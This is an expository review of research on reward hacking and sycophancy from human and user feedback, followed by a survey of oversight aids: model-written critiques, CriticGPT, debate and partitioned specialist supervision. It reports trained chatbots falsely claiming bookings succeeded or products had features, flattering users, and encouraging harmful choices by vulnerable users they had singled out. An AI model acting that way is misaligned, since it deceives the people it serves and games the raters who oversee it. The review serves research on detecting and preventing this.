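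The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model deliberately. They argued that a rater with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. Earlier research on AI debate had also used judges who could not read the story. They added that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do so. Because they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, they stood by their description of the result as unintended. They accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended, and described the trained model as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers give a flaw in order to study it.

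Parts of this reply are persuasive. Raters with error rates of 41% to 43% had evidently learned little from the story, so a judge who has not read it knows roughly as much as they did. In practice, judges also often cannot see the source.

But the reply doesn't fit the published description very well. Wen and colleagues wrote that they studied a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with other experiments that used unusual rewards. The critics say the paper does not mention the missing text. An appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without a story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy a short piece of it. A reader could not have worked out from the appendix what each model saw. The comparison with debate research is also incomplete, because judges in the study that supplied the task-specific ratings had no time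 limit and had aids such as a tool that checked quotations.

Hiding the story from the reward model is a more severe handicap than time pressure on the raters alone. Even raters who know only 15% of the answers and guess the rest choose the right one 57.5% of the time, and a reward model that learns this small preference for correct answers can make the policy much more accurate. To do so on new questions, it has to connect the raters' choices with something in the story. If it never sees the story, it loses most of the information that makes weak raters useful and learns mainly which kinds of argument they like.

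The repaired experiment does not test the effect of time pressure either, because its reward model can consult the whole story on every question. Neither team ran the experiment that would. It would give the policy and reward model the full story, train the reward model on verdicts from raters who had only three minutes, and have similar raters judge the policy before and after training.

The measurement of the raters holds up best. Nothing in the re-examination suggests that Wen and colleagues miscounted the verdicts or gave the raters the wrong text. The raters, who had the story, accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the starting one. A policy trained to satisfy a judge unable to check its arguments also convinced people who could check them a little.

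The experiment does not support the claim, as originally stated, that ordinary preference training had this effect on the reading questions. The policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the experiment could not show that it would learn to persuade when it could have improved honestly. The size of the effect is even less likely to carry over to a properly built system.

The programming result is sounder. Most problem descriptions reached the policy in full, and the researchers disclosed the reward's flaws, which they based on real raters' habits. The result supports a limited conclusion, that a model trained to pass a few simple tests can get better at passing them without getting better at programming, and that raters who rely on similar tests will approve its work more often. A developer who already has a full set of tests would normally train on all of them, so the result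 matters most where no thorough automatic check exists.

### Experiments in which the model knew the facts

Earlier work had linked preference training to untruthfulness, but without a clean test of this kind. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study of sycophancy found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training against models of their preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness. The study's main experiments used natural prompts, but Wen and colleagues point out that its test of whether people could be misled used a prompt telling the model to deceive them. That test therefore does not show what training does by itself.

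Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoided the main fault in the reading experiment by giving the policy the information it needed. The policy was a chatbot that advised customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see at most the price. After the conversation, the customer bought a product or left, then rated the service.

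A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customers. It made the purchases and supplied the preferences, with 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers scored each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

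As training progressed, satisfaction rose steadily while the average purchase score fell below zero. By the end, customers would have been better off on average buying nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three available televisions had it, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did.

Liang and colleagues then trained a chatbot in the same way, except that the simulated customer learned something about how the purchase had turned out before giving the rating. Satisfaction and purchase scores now rose together. This comparison is better evidence about the cause than the one in the reading experiment, because the chatbot had the facts in both versions and only the rater's information changed.

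A second study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested the chatbots' statements directly, using three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In one version the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the chatbot's information did not specify whether it had the feature. Another language model classified what the chatbot told the customer. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

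| What the chatbot's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature | Described the feature accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Product had the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Product lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Average accuracy across the three versions fell from 71% to 44%. During the same training, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. If the researchers had tested only products with the feature, they would have concluded that training made the chatbot more accurate.

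The middle row differs from the reading experiment, where the policy usually lacked the answer but had to choose one anyway. Here, the chatbot could answer that it didn't know, and before training it usually gave that answer. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. These estimates changed much less than the model's statements about the products, which suggests that training mostly changed its statements and not its beliefs.

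The weakness of both studies is that the training preferences came from a simulated customer, which may be easier to fool than a person, or fooled by different things. The setting is also extreme, because a customer who sees only prices cannot catch a false claim before rating it. The studies show that preference training can widen the gap when the rater cannot see the facts, but not how far it widens when a person can check some of them.

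The table puts these experiments side by side according to what the policy and the source of its reward could see.

| Experiment | Could the policy see the facts? | Could the reward depend on them? | Correctness after training | Approval after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Rarely | Hardly at all | About the same | Higher |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Mostly | Only through two easy tests | About the same | Higher |
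| Chandna and colleagues, shortened story | Rarely | Hardly at all | About the same | Not measured |
| Chandna and colleagues, full story | Yes | Yes | Higher | Not measured |
| Liang and colleagues, immediate rating | Yes | No | Lower | Higher (simulated) |
| Liang and colleagues, rating after the outcome | Yes | Yes, in part | Higher | Higher (simulated) |

For the shopping experiments, the correctness column shows purchase scores. Correctness rose only where the reward could depend more than superficially on the facts. The early OpenAI work, in which training reduced fabrication on tasks that came with a source text, also fits this pattern. The pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways, but it gives developers a reason to ask before training whether the reward would change if a plausible answer were false.

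### A checklist for such experiments

Similar faults affect other research on misbehaving models. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, review studies of deception and related behaviour and recommend making claims only as strong as the controls support. Their examples and the dispute over the reading experiment suggest the following checks for comparing approval and correctness.

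- Read the exact text that the policy, the reward model and the raters receive, after any shortening. For a sample of questions, have someone try to find the answer using only what each of them had. High agreement between labels can hide missing information. Gupta and colleagues examined a deception test that claimed 97.1% agreement with people and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to judge them.

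- Count how often the model gives each answer, before and after training. A model that always chooses B will show no change in correctness whatever it learns about arguing. Swapping the order of the options exposes this quickly.

- Give the reward model the material its raters had, and take its training labels from raters working under the limits that the experiment is about. Otherwise the result may come from what the reward model could not see, which says little about the raters.

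- Choose a task and a time limit at which raters are clearly better than chance on the starting model's outputs, and repeat part of the experiment with a longer limit.

- Train one control on the gold label and another on something harmless and unrelated. The first shows whether the model can learn the task from the inputs it gets. The second shows how much changes under any training at all. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model on nothing worse than unpopular tastes in art and design, an automatic judge still classed 5.9% of its coherent answers to other questions as misaligned.

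- Include questions on which the welcome answer is false and questions on which the information is missing. Report the results for each kind separately, along with the share of right and wrong outputs that raters accept and the rule for counting "unsure".

- Change one part of the set-up at a time when looking for a cause, and train each version more than once. Two runs of the same code may settle on different habits, as the models that always answered A or always answered B did.

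- Have people give the verdicts that the conclusion depends on. Where software has to judge, score the same outputs under several settings. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the measured rate of misbehaviour ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

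## Training on the reactions of users

Companies that run chatbots also collect feedback from users, who can click a thumbs-up, pick one of two answers or leave a heart. This feedback is free, and companies can learn something from it about what their customers like. Developers therefore have good reasons to train on it as well as on the judgements of hired raters.

Hired raters have guidelines and are paid for their time, and some experiments also pay them for accuracy. Users have no instructions, gain nothing by rating accurately and may spend only seconds on a reaction. They also have a personal stake in the answer that hired raters lack. For example, someone who asks whether to leave a steady job for a risky venture may enjoy hearing "yes".

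Users know what they wanted, whereas a hired rater has to guess. Partly for this reason, *Search Arena* treats the answer a user prefers as the one that suits that user, not as the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some users vote without reading. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a site where visitors at a research conference and online compared two models' answers. The organisers counted a vote only if the visitor had taken long enough to have read both. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained.

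Most users don't react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in a thousand messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart. The training data counted every other message as a negative example, so a correct answer that drew no reaction had the same label as a wrong one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who disputed the reading experiment in the previous section, accept that models trained on user feedback have misled people in real products. They doubt only that the experiment shows how much models trained on hired raters' feedback do the same. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already explained one difference between the two kinds of training. A model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks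 that work on raters in general. But a user's own messages may reveal which tricks would work on that user.

Suppose 2% of people reward a reply that encourages a bad decision (+1) and 98% punish it (−1). If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the reply's average reward is −0.96 and training suppresses it. If the conversation reveals which group a person belongs to, the reply's reward from the 2% is +1, and training can teach the model to give that reply only to them. Much the same applies to hired raters who chat with the model themselves before rating it.

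### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Within a week of the withdrawal, the company published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other things, the update changed the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

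The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at random, and they seemed to like it. But the company judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of other qualities would probably pass.

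Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy in this round, although the company had discussed that risk for a while. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the sycophancy clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

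OpenAI was much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial alone. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated that signal's effect.

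The episode shows that users' approval can rise while a model gets worse by its developer's own standards. It does not measure the gap between approval and correctness, because neither account gives figures for factual accuracy.

OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception or personality block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction. These were plans, so the two accounts can't show how well they worked.

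### What arena votes reveal

Companies rarely publish their users' reactions, but public chat arenas publish their visitors' votes. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which also supplied the general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. Visitors can pick the better of two answers, vote for a tie or vote for "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

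The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation that ran the arena added terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁·d₁ + γ₂·d₂ + …

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. The β scores then rank the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold type. When the difference in length rose by one standard deviation, the longer answer's odds of winning rose by about 28%.

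Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a similar correction to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After adjusting for length, formatting and wording together, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in bold type went with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8% higher odds. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. The table shows some models that moved on the two public leaderboards.

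| Arena and date | Model | Rank by raw votes | Rank after style correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |

Users also vote more often for answers with a positive tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to classify the tone of answers on Chatbot Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

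Length and layout can be part of what makes an answer better, so correcting for them may not bring a ranking closer to the models' actual ability. To test this, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and corrected rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. For the 32 models with scores on GPQA Diamond, the science questions discussed earlier, the rank correlation was 0.75 with the raw votes, 0.74 after correcting for formatting and 0.66 after the full correction. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though never by more than chance could explain. The correction shows how much a ranking depends on style, but there is no evidence that it makes the ranking more accurate.

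A correlation of 0.75 shows that models which win votes also tend to answer hard questions correctly, but not that individual voters can tell which answer is correct. Suppose one model is right on 80% of questions and another on 60%, with independent errors, so that exactly one is right on 44% of questions. If voters recognise the right answer in 12% of those cases and otherwise choose at random, the better model wins 51.2% of the votes. Several thousand votes would be enough to rank it first. But a difference in style that raised its rival's odds by 5% would cancel the lead, and the associations of votes with length and bold type are larger than that. Votes can therefore separate strong models from weak ones even when the order of two similar models depends mostly on style.

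Testing whether votes reflect correctness requires answers with known errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports such a test, in which crowdworkers and language models rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. These judges were not users rating answers to their own questions.

### Experiments on user feedback

Williams and colleagues studied the effects of repeatedly training a model on user feedback. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model to make replies like those in the highest-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the lowest-rated ones less likely.

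In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after such training.

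The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Two remedies worked poorly. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot in the booking setting from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

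These results show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't show how many real users do so. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they concede that one setting, in which harmful choices always turned out pleasantly for the user, was unrealistic. The models are also old and small by current standards.

#### A test on live users

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's messages would receive a heart from users, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned each user one of three versions of the chatbot, trained with no, moderate or heavy weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

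| Measure | No weight | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of one in a thousand, the 28% rise means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The researchers describe the fall in helpfulness as 16%, but that percentage means little because such scores have an arbitrary zero point. If these are ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, a drop of 0.25 means a typical answer from the first version would win about 56% of comparisons with one from the third.

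Users often left a heart when saying goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The heavily trained chatbot learned to end conversations for no reason, sometimes repeating its farewell turn after turn. Its tone also became more cheerful, but its answers stayed about the same length.

The study did not measure whether the chatbot's factual accuracy changed. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Yet its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, so a reward model can predict approval well even when it judges correctness poorly.

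### Signs that approval and correctness are separating

The clearest warning sign is user approval rising while checked accuracy stays flat. A developer can look for this during an A/B test by sampling answers at random from each version and having experts check those that make factual claims. The sample must include answers that users did not react to. With 1,000 checked answers per version and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could miss a smaller decline.

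Accuracy checks are slow, but some warning signs are quicker to find. Another measure of quality may fall while approval rises. At Meta, the helpfulness score fell even though training also rewarded helpfulness. A phrase or habit may also suddenly become common. In Han and colleagues' moderate version, the use of "bye" had nearly tripled although the researchers saw no obvious misbehaviour when they read its replies, so counting phrases can reveal a change before people notice it. If approval has risen, the developer can also compare answers of similar length, tone and formatting. A gain that disappears in this comparison probably came from presentation.

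Averages can hide harm to a small group, so a developer should also break the results down by topic and kind of user. At Meta, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. To look for targeting, the developer can send the same request while varying the description of the user, and check whether the facts or advice change. Some versions should describe a user who sounds dependent or states a false belief. Williams and colleagues warn that these requests should resemble the training conversations, because general tests missed the behaviour in their models.

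If users rate an answer highly at once but think less of it after acting on it, training on the immediate rating rewards something other than correctness. A developer can ask some users again a week later, when they know whether the ticket arrived. And when experienced testers feel that something is off although every metric looks good, as happened at OpenAI, someone should find out what they noticed and measure it before release.

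## Giving raters help or replacing them

A developer who finds that raters accept too many wrong answers can help them judge better, or hand the judging to experts, tests or software. Either remedy works only if the new verdicts match gold labels more often. The false positive rate on wrong outputs that look right matters most, because training on flawed ratings encourages such outputs.

Raters can lower their false positive rate just by becoming more suspicious, so a low rate does not by itself show that they judge accurately. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and raters accept 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is then 60%. If a warning that the model makes mistakes lowers both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points, raters accept fewer wrong outputs but are still 60% accurate. Their accuracy rises to 70% if an aid instead lowers their acceptance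 of wrong outputs to 40% without changing their acceptance of right ones.

### More time and more of the source

Raters who are rushed or can't see the source should do better with longer sessions and the source on the screen. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the QuALITY reading test that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. Extra time can therefore help a lot on some questions, but the researchers chose these ones for this difference, so they don't show how much it helps on average.

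Time helps raters less when they lack knowledge or don't use the time well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers reviewed Python code containing planted bugs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per example. Language models still caught many more of the bugs. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, think the main reason is that the contractors made fewer comments. They also cite gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs.

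Mercor advertises a rate of $50 an hour for generalists, so a 50-minute review would cost about $42. At that price, reviewing one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts in OpenAI's early work would cost about $1.3 million.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can also read the output first and write a critique, a list of possible faults for the rater to check. Checking a reported fault is often easier than finding it. If the reported fault is that a program fails on an empty list, the rater can run the program on an empty list.

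Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of one aspect of a long passage, such as a story's setting. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, including deliberately misleading ones that each had a flaw that was hard to detect. Raters listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. Half of the raters also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

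Raters found the planted flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is close to the test that matters, because the writers had designed the flaws to escape notice.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged 71% of the objections from raters with help to be valid, and 73% of those from raters without it. Raters with help made more objections, so they made more valid ones per summary (0.96, compared with 0.62 without help), but these figures imply that they also made more invalid ones (about 0.39, compared with 0.23). All of these summaries were flawed, so the experiment couldn't show how often a mistaken objection would make raters reject a good summary.

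#### CriticGPT and invented faults

McAleese and colleagues trained a much stronger critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train the critic by RLHF. The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on the researchers' automatic tests.

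CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers also tried it on bugs in ChatGPT's ordinary output, where contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That figure is less informative because it measures preference, and because a rater had already noticed every bug in this set, so it doesn't show whether CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

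CriticGPT also invented faults and raised trivial ones more often than people did. Critiques that list more problems catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its reward-model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

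The right balance depends partly on how often the model being judged is wrong. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong programs and 20% of right ones. If half of 100 programs are wrong, it flags 40 wrong ones and 10 right ones. If only ten are wrong, it flags 8 wrong ones and 18 right ones. A rater who always agreed with the critic would then be 80% accurate, while one who approved everything without reading it would be 90% accurate. As a model improves, its critic therefore has to raise fewer false alarms to remain useful.

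The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly tasks other than coding, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and 24% of the time decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is suggestive, but the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had criticised, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. The data also had no gold labels, so some reviewers may have believed mistaken critiques.

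McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on ratings made with critiques, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but acknowledged that it might not, because critics could introduce new biases that all the raters share.

### Improving or deferring

A rater with an assistant can become more accurate by checking its claims or simply by agreeing with it. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, a rater who always defers to it is also right 80% of the time, and is wrong whenever the assistant is. A rater who checks, accepting 95% of the assistant's correct verdicts and rejecting 40% of its wrong ones, is right 84% of the time, which is only slightly better. The gap is much larger if the assistant's accuracy falls to 50%, when the rater who checks is right 67.5% of the time and the one who defers only 50%.

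A researcher who wants to tell these raters apart should therefore deliberately include some wrong advice, such as an invented fault in a correct program, and report accuracy on those cases separately. A rise in overall accuracy isn't enough to distinguish them, because it may only mean that the assistant judges the work better than the raters do.

Deferring to an assistant also makes raters' errors more alike. In an earlier example, 101 raters were each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, and their majority verdict was right about 98% of the time. If all 101 defer to an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority verdict is right only 80% of the time. A reward model trained on their verdicts could then learn the assistant's mistakes. Real raters already share many errors, so deferring would reduce the majority's accuracy by less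 than this example suggests, but a developer should still measure the accuracy of both pooled verdicts and single raters.

Raters in the experiments on critiques checked them to some extent. Saunders and colleagues found the model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones, so the share of valid objections would probably have fallen more than it did if raters had adopted them indiscriminately. McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a review already filled in with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often deleted comments, and the resulting reviews contained fewer invented and trivial faults than CriticGPT's own. They added comments less often, and their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors thus mainly filtered the comments, which reduces false alarms but does not catch faults that the critic misses.

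People are worse at filtering claims when they don't know the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, when participants had low confidence, models arguing for a false answer were as persuasive as models arguing for a true one. False arguments were relatively less persuasive only to participants who were already confident of the right answer. But participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so only about 12% of initial answers were both confident and right. The questions were deliberately hard, but the tasks for which raters need an assistant are hard too.

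### Debate between models

A critique gives the rater one side of the case. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge who knows less than either model chooses between the answers. Proponents hope that lying will be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and replies to the judge's questions. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

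Michael and colleagues ran the experiment with people as debaters, to imitate models more skilled than those of the time. The debaters could read a long science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it that the software had confirmed were genuine. In each round, the debaters could together reveal up to about 1.8% of the story. Judges could rarely guess the answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates they started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

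The judge decided when to stop, and received the score:

Score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who is 80% sure and requests no extra rounds scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong. This is a proper scoring rule. The small penalty for each extra round discourages judges from requesting rounds that are unlikely to change their minds. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, which affected only their place on a leaderboard.

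Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Debate's advantage was larger when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Those consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time, while the wrong answer won only 16% of debates. The consultancy figures imply that consultants who argued for the right answer succeeded about 88% of the time.

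The comparison is deliberately harsh on consultancy, because a real model may be right more than half the time. If the consultant were right 90% of the time and judges accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would be about 85%, slightly higher than with debate. But they would still accept 40% of the consultant's wrong answers, so debate would remain attractive where wrong answers do the most harm.

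The judges differed from typical raters. All 19 participants worked for New York University, most belonged to its debating team, and six were on the research team. They also learned the right answer after each session, which helped them improve. The researchers introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, so the judges may have had different amounts of practice.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough to deceive as a consultant or argue as a debater. Their error analysis is consistent with this. In 46% of the errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the errors in human consultancies,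 the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant might do more often.

Later work used stronger models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used QuALITY and, according to McAleese and colleagues, found that the judges' accuracy correlated positively with the debaters' persuasiveness. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered more kinds of task and used language models as judges. Outside the reading tasks, judges that were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone. Even on the reading tasks, judges did worse with debate than when they were given the article.

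In a reading task, an honest debater can settle a dispute by quoting the story, but a debater who is right about a point of chemistry may have nothing to quote that a non-chemist would recognise as decisive. The evidence that debate helps is therefore strongest for raters who cannot see the source or have no time to read it, and weaker for raters who lack subject knowledge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some evidence from human judges outside fiction, using claims about COVID-19. The judges either accepted the scientific consensus or were sceptical of it, and both groups were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. When judges who accepted the consensus stayed wrong, their confidence rose more after consultancies (20.0%) than after debates (9.9%). The study compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies, but each person judged several claims,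 so each format had far fewer than 448 independent judges.

### Specialists who only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't heart disease.

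The method needs multiple-choice questions with one specialist for each option. For each question, the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the researcher has the answer. Otherwise, the reply rules out one option, and the researcher can combine many such replies to measure how accurate a model is.

Let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy, and q the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option. A right answer always avoids it. If the model is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of them. The model therefore chooses the ruled-out option on a share (1 − A)/(K − 1) of the questions, which gives:

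A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists have ruled out one of four options on each of 1,000 questions, and the model chose the ruled-out option on 100 of them. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The 100 known errors are about a third of the model's errors, because each wrong answer had a one-in-three chance of being the option ruled out.

These labels contain less information than full answers. With 1,000 ruled-out options, the margin of error on the 70% is about 5.6 points, compared with 2.8 points for 1,000 complete answers. Matching the precision of complete answers would take about 3.9 times as many labels. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it would take 71 times as many.

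The specialists' mistakes also have a larger effect, because the formula multiplies each extra conflict by three. If they wrongly rule out the correct answer on 20 of the 1,000 questions, the expected estimate falls from 70% to 66.4%.

The specialists judge the question without seeing the model's answer, so the model can't persuade them, and training it to sound convincing wouldn't raise its score. However, the method measures average accuracy and usually can't show whether a particular answer is right.

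Yin and colleagues have not tested the method with human specialists. They made the specialists' verdicts from existing answer keys, so their experiments test the arithmetic but not whether a cardiologist's "no" is reliable. On GPQA, the science test discussed earlier, the method estimated a small model's accuracy at 59.2%, averaged over three runs, compared with 59.5% from the full key. With only 120 ruled-out options, the estimate from a single run had a standard deviation of more than 9 points. They also used verdicts made this way to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising a model's work, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

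#### When the parts are also contested

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute question whether dividing up a hard judgement makes it easy. They consider how people could check safety research done by AI systems. Part of such a check might be deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another. Most proposals for dividing up work assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts may disagree even about a part like this.

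They accept that dividing a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether this is true of such research. The parts of a diagnosis may often be easier to judge, but a disease can affect both the heart and the kidneys, and then the cardiologist's question has no clear answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need changes to handle overlapping fields and uncertain specialists.

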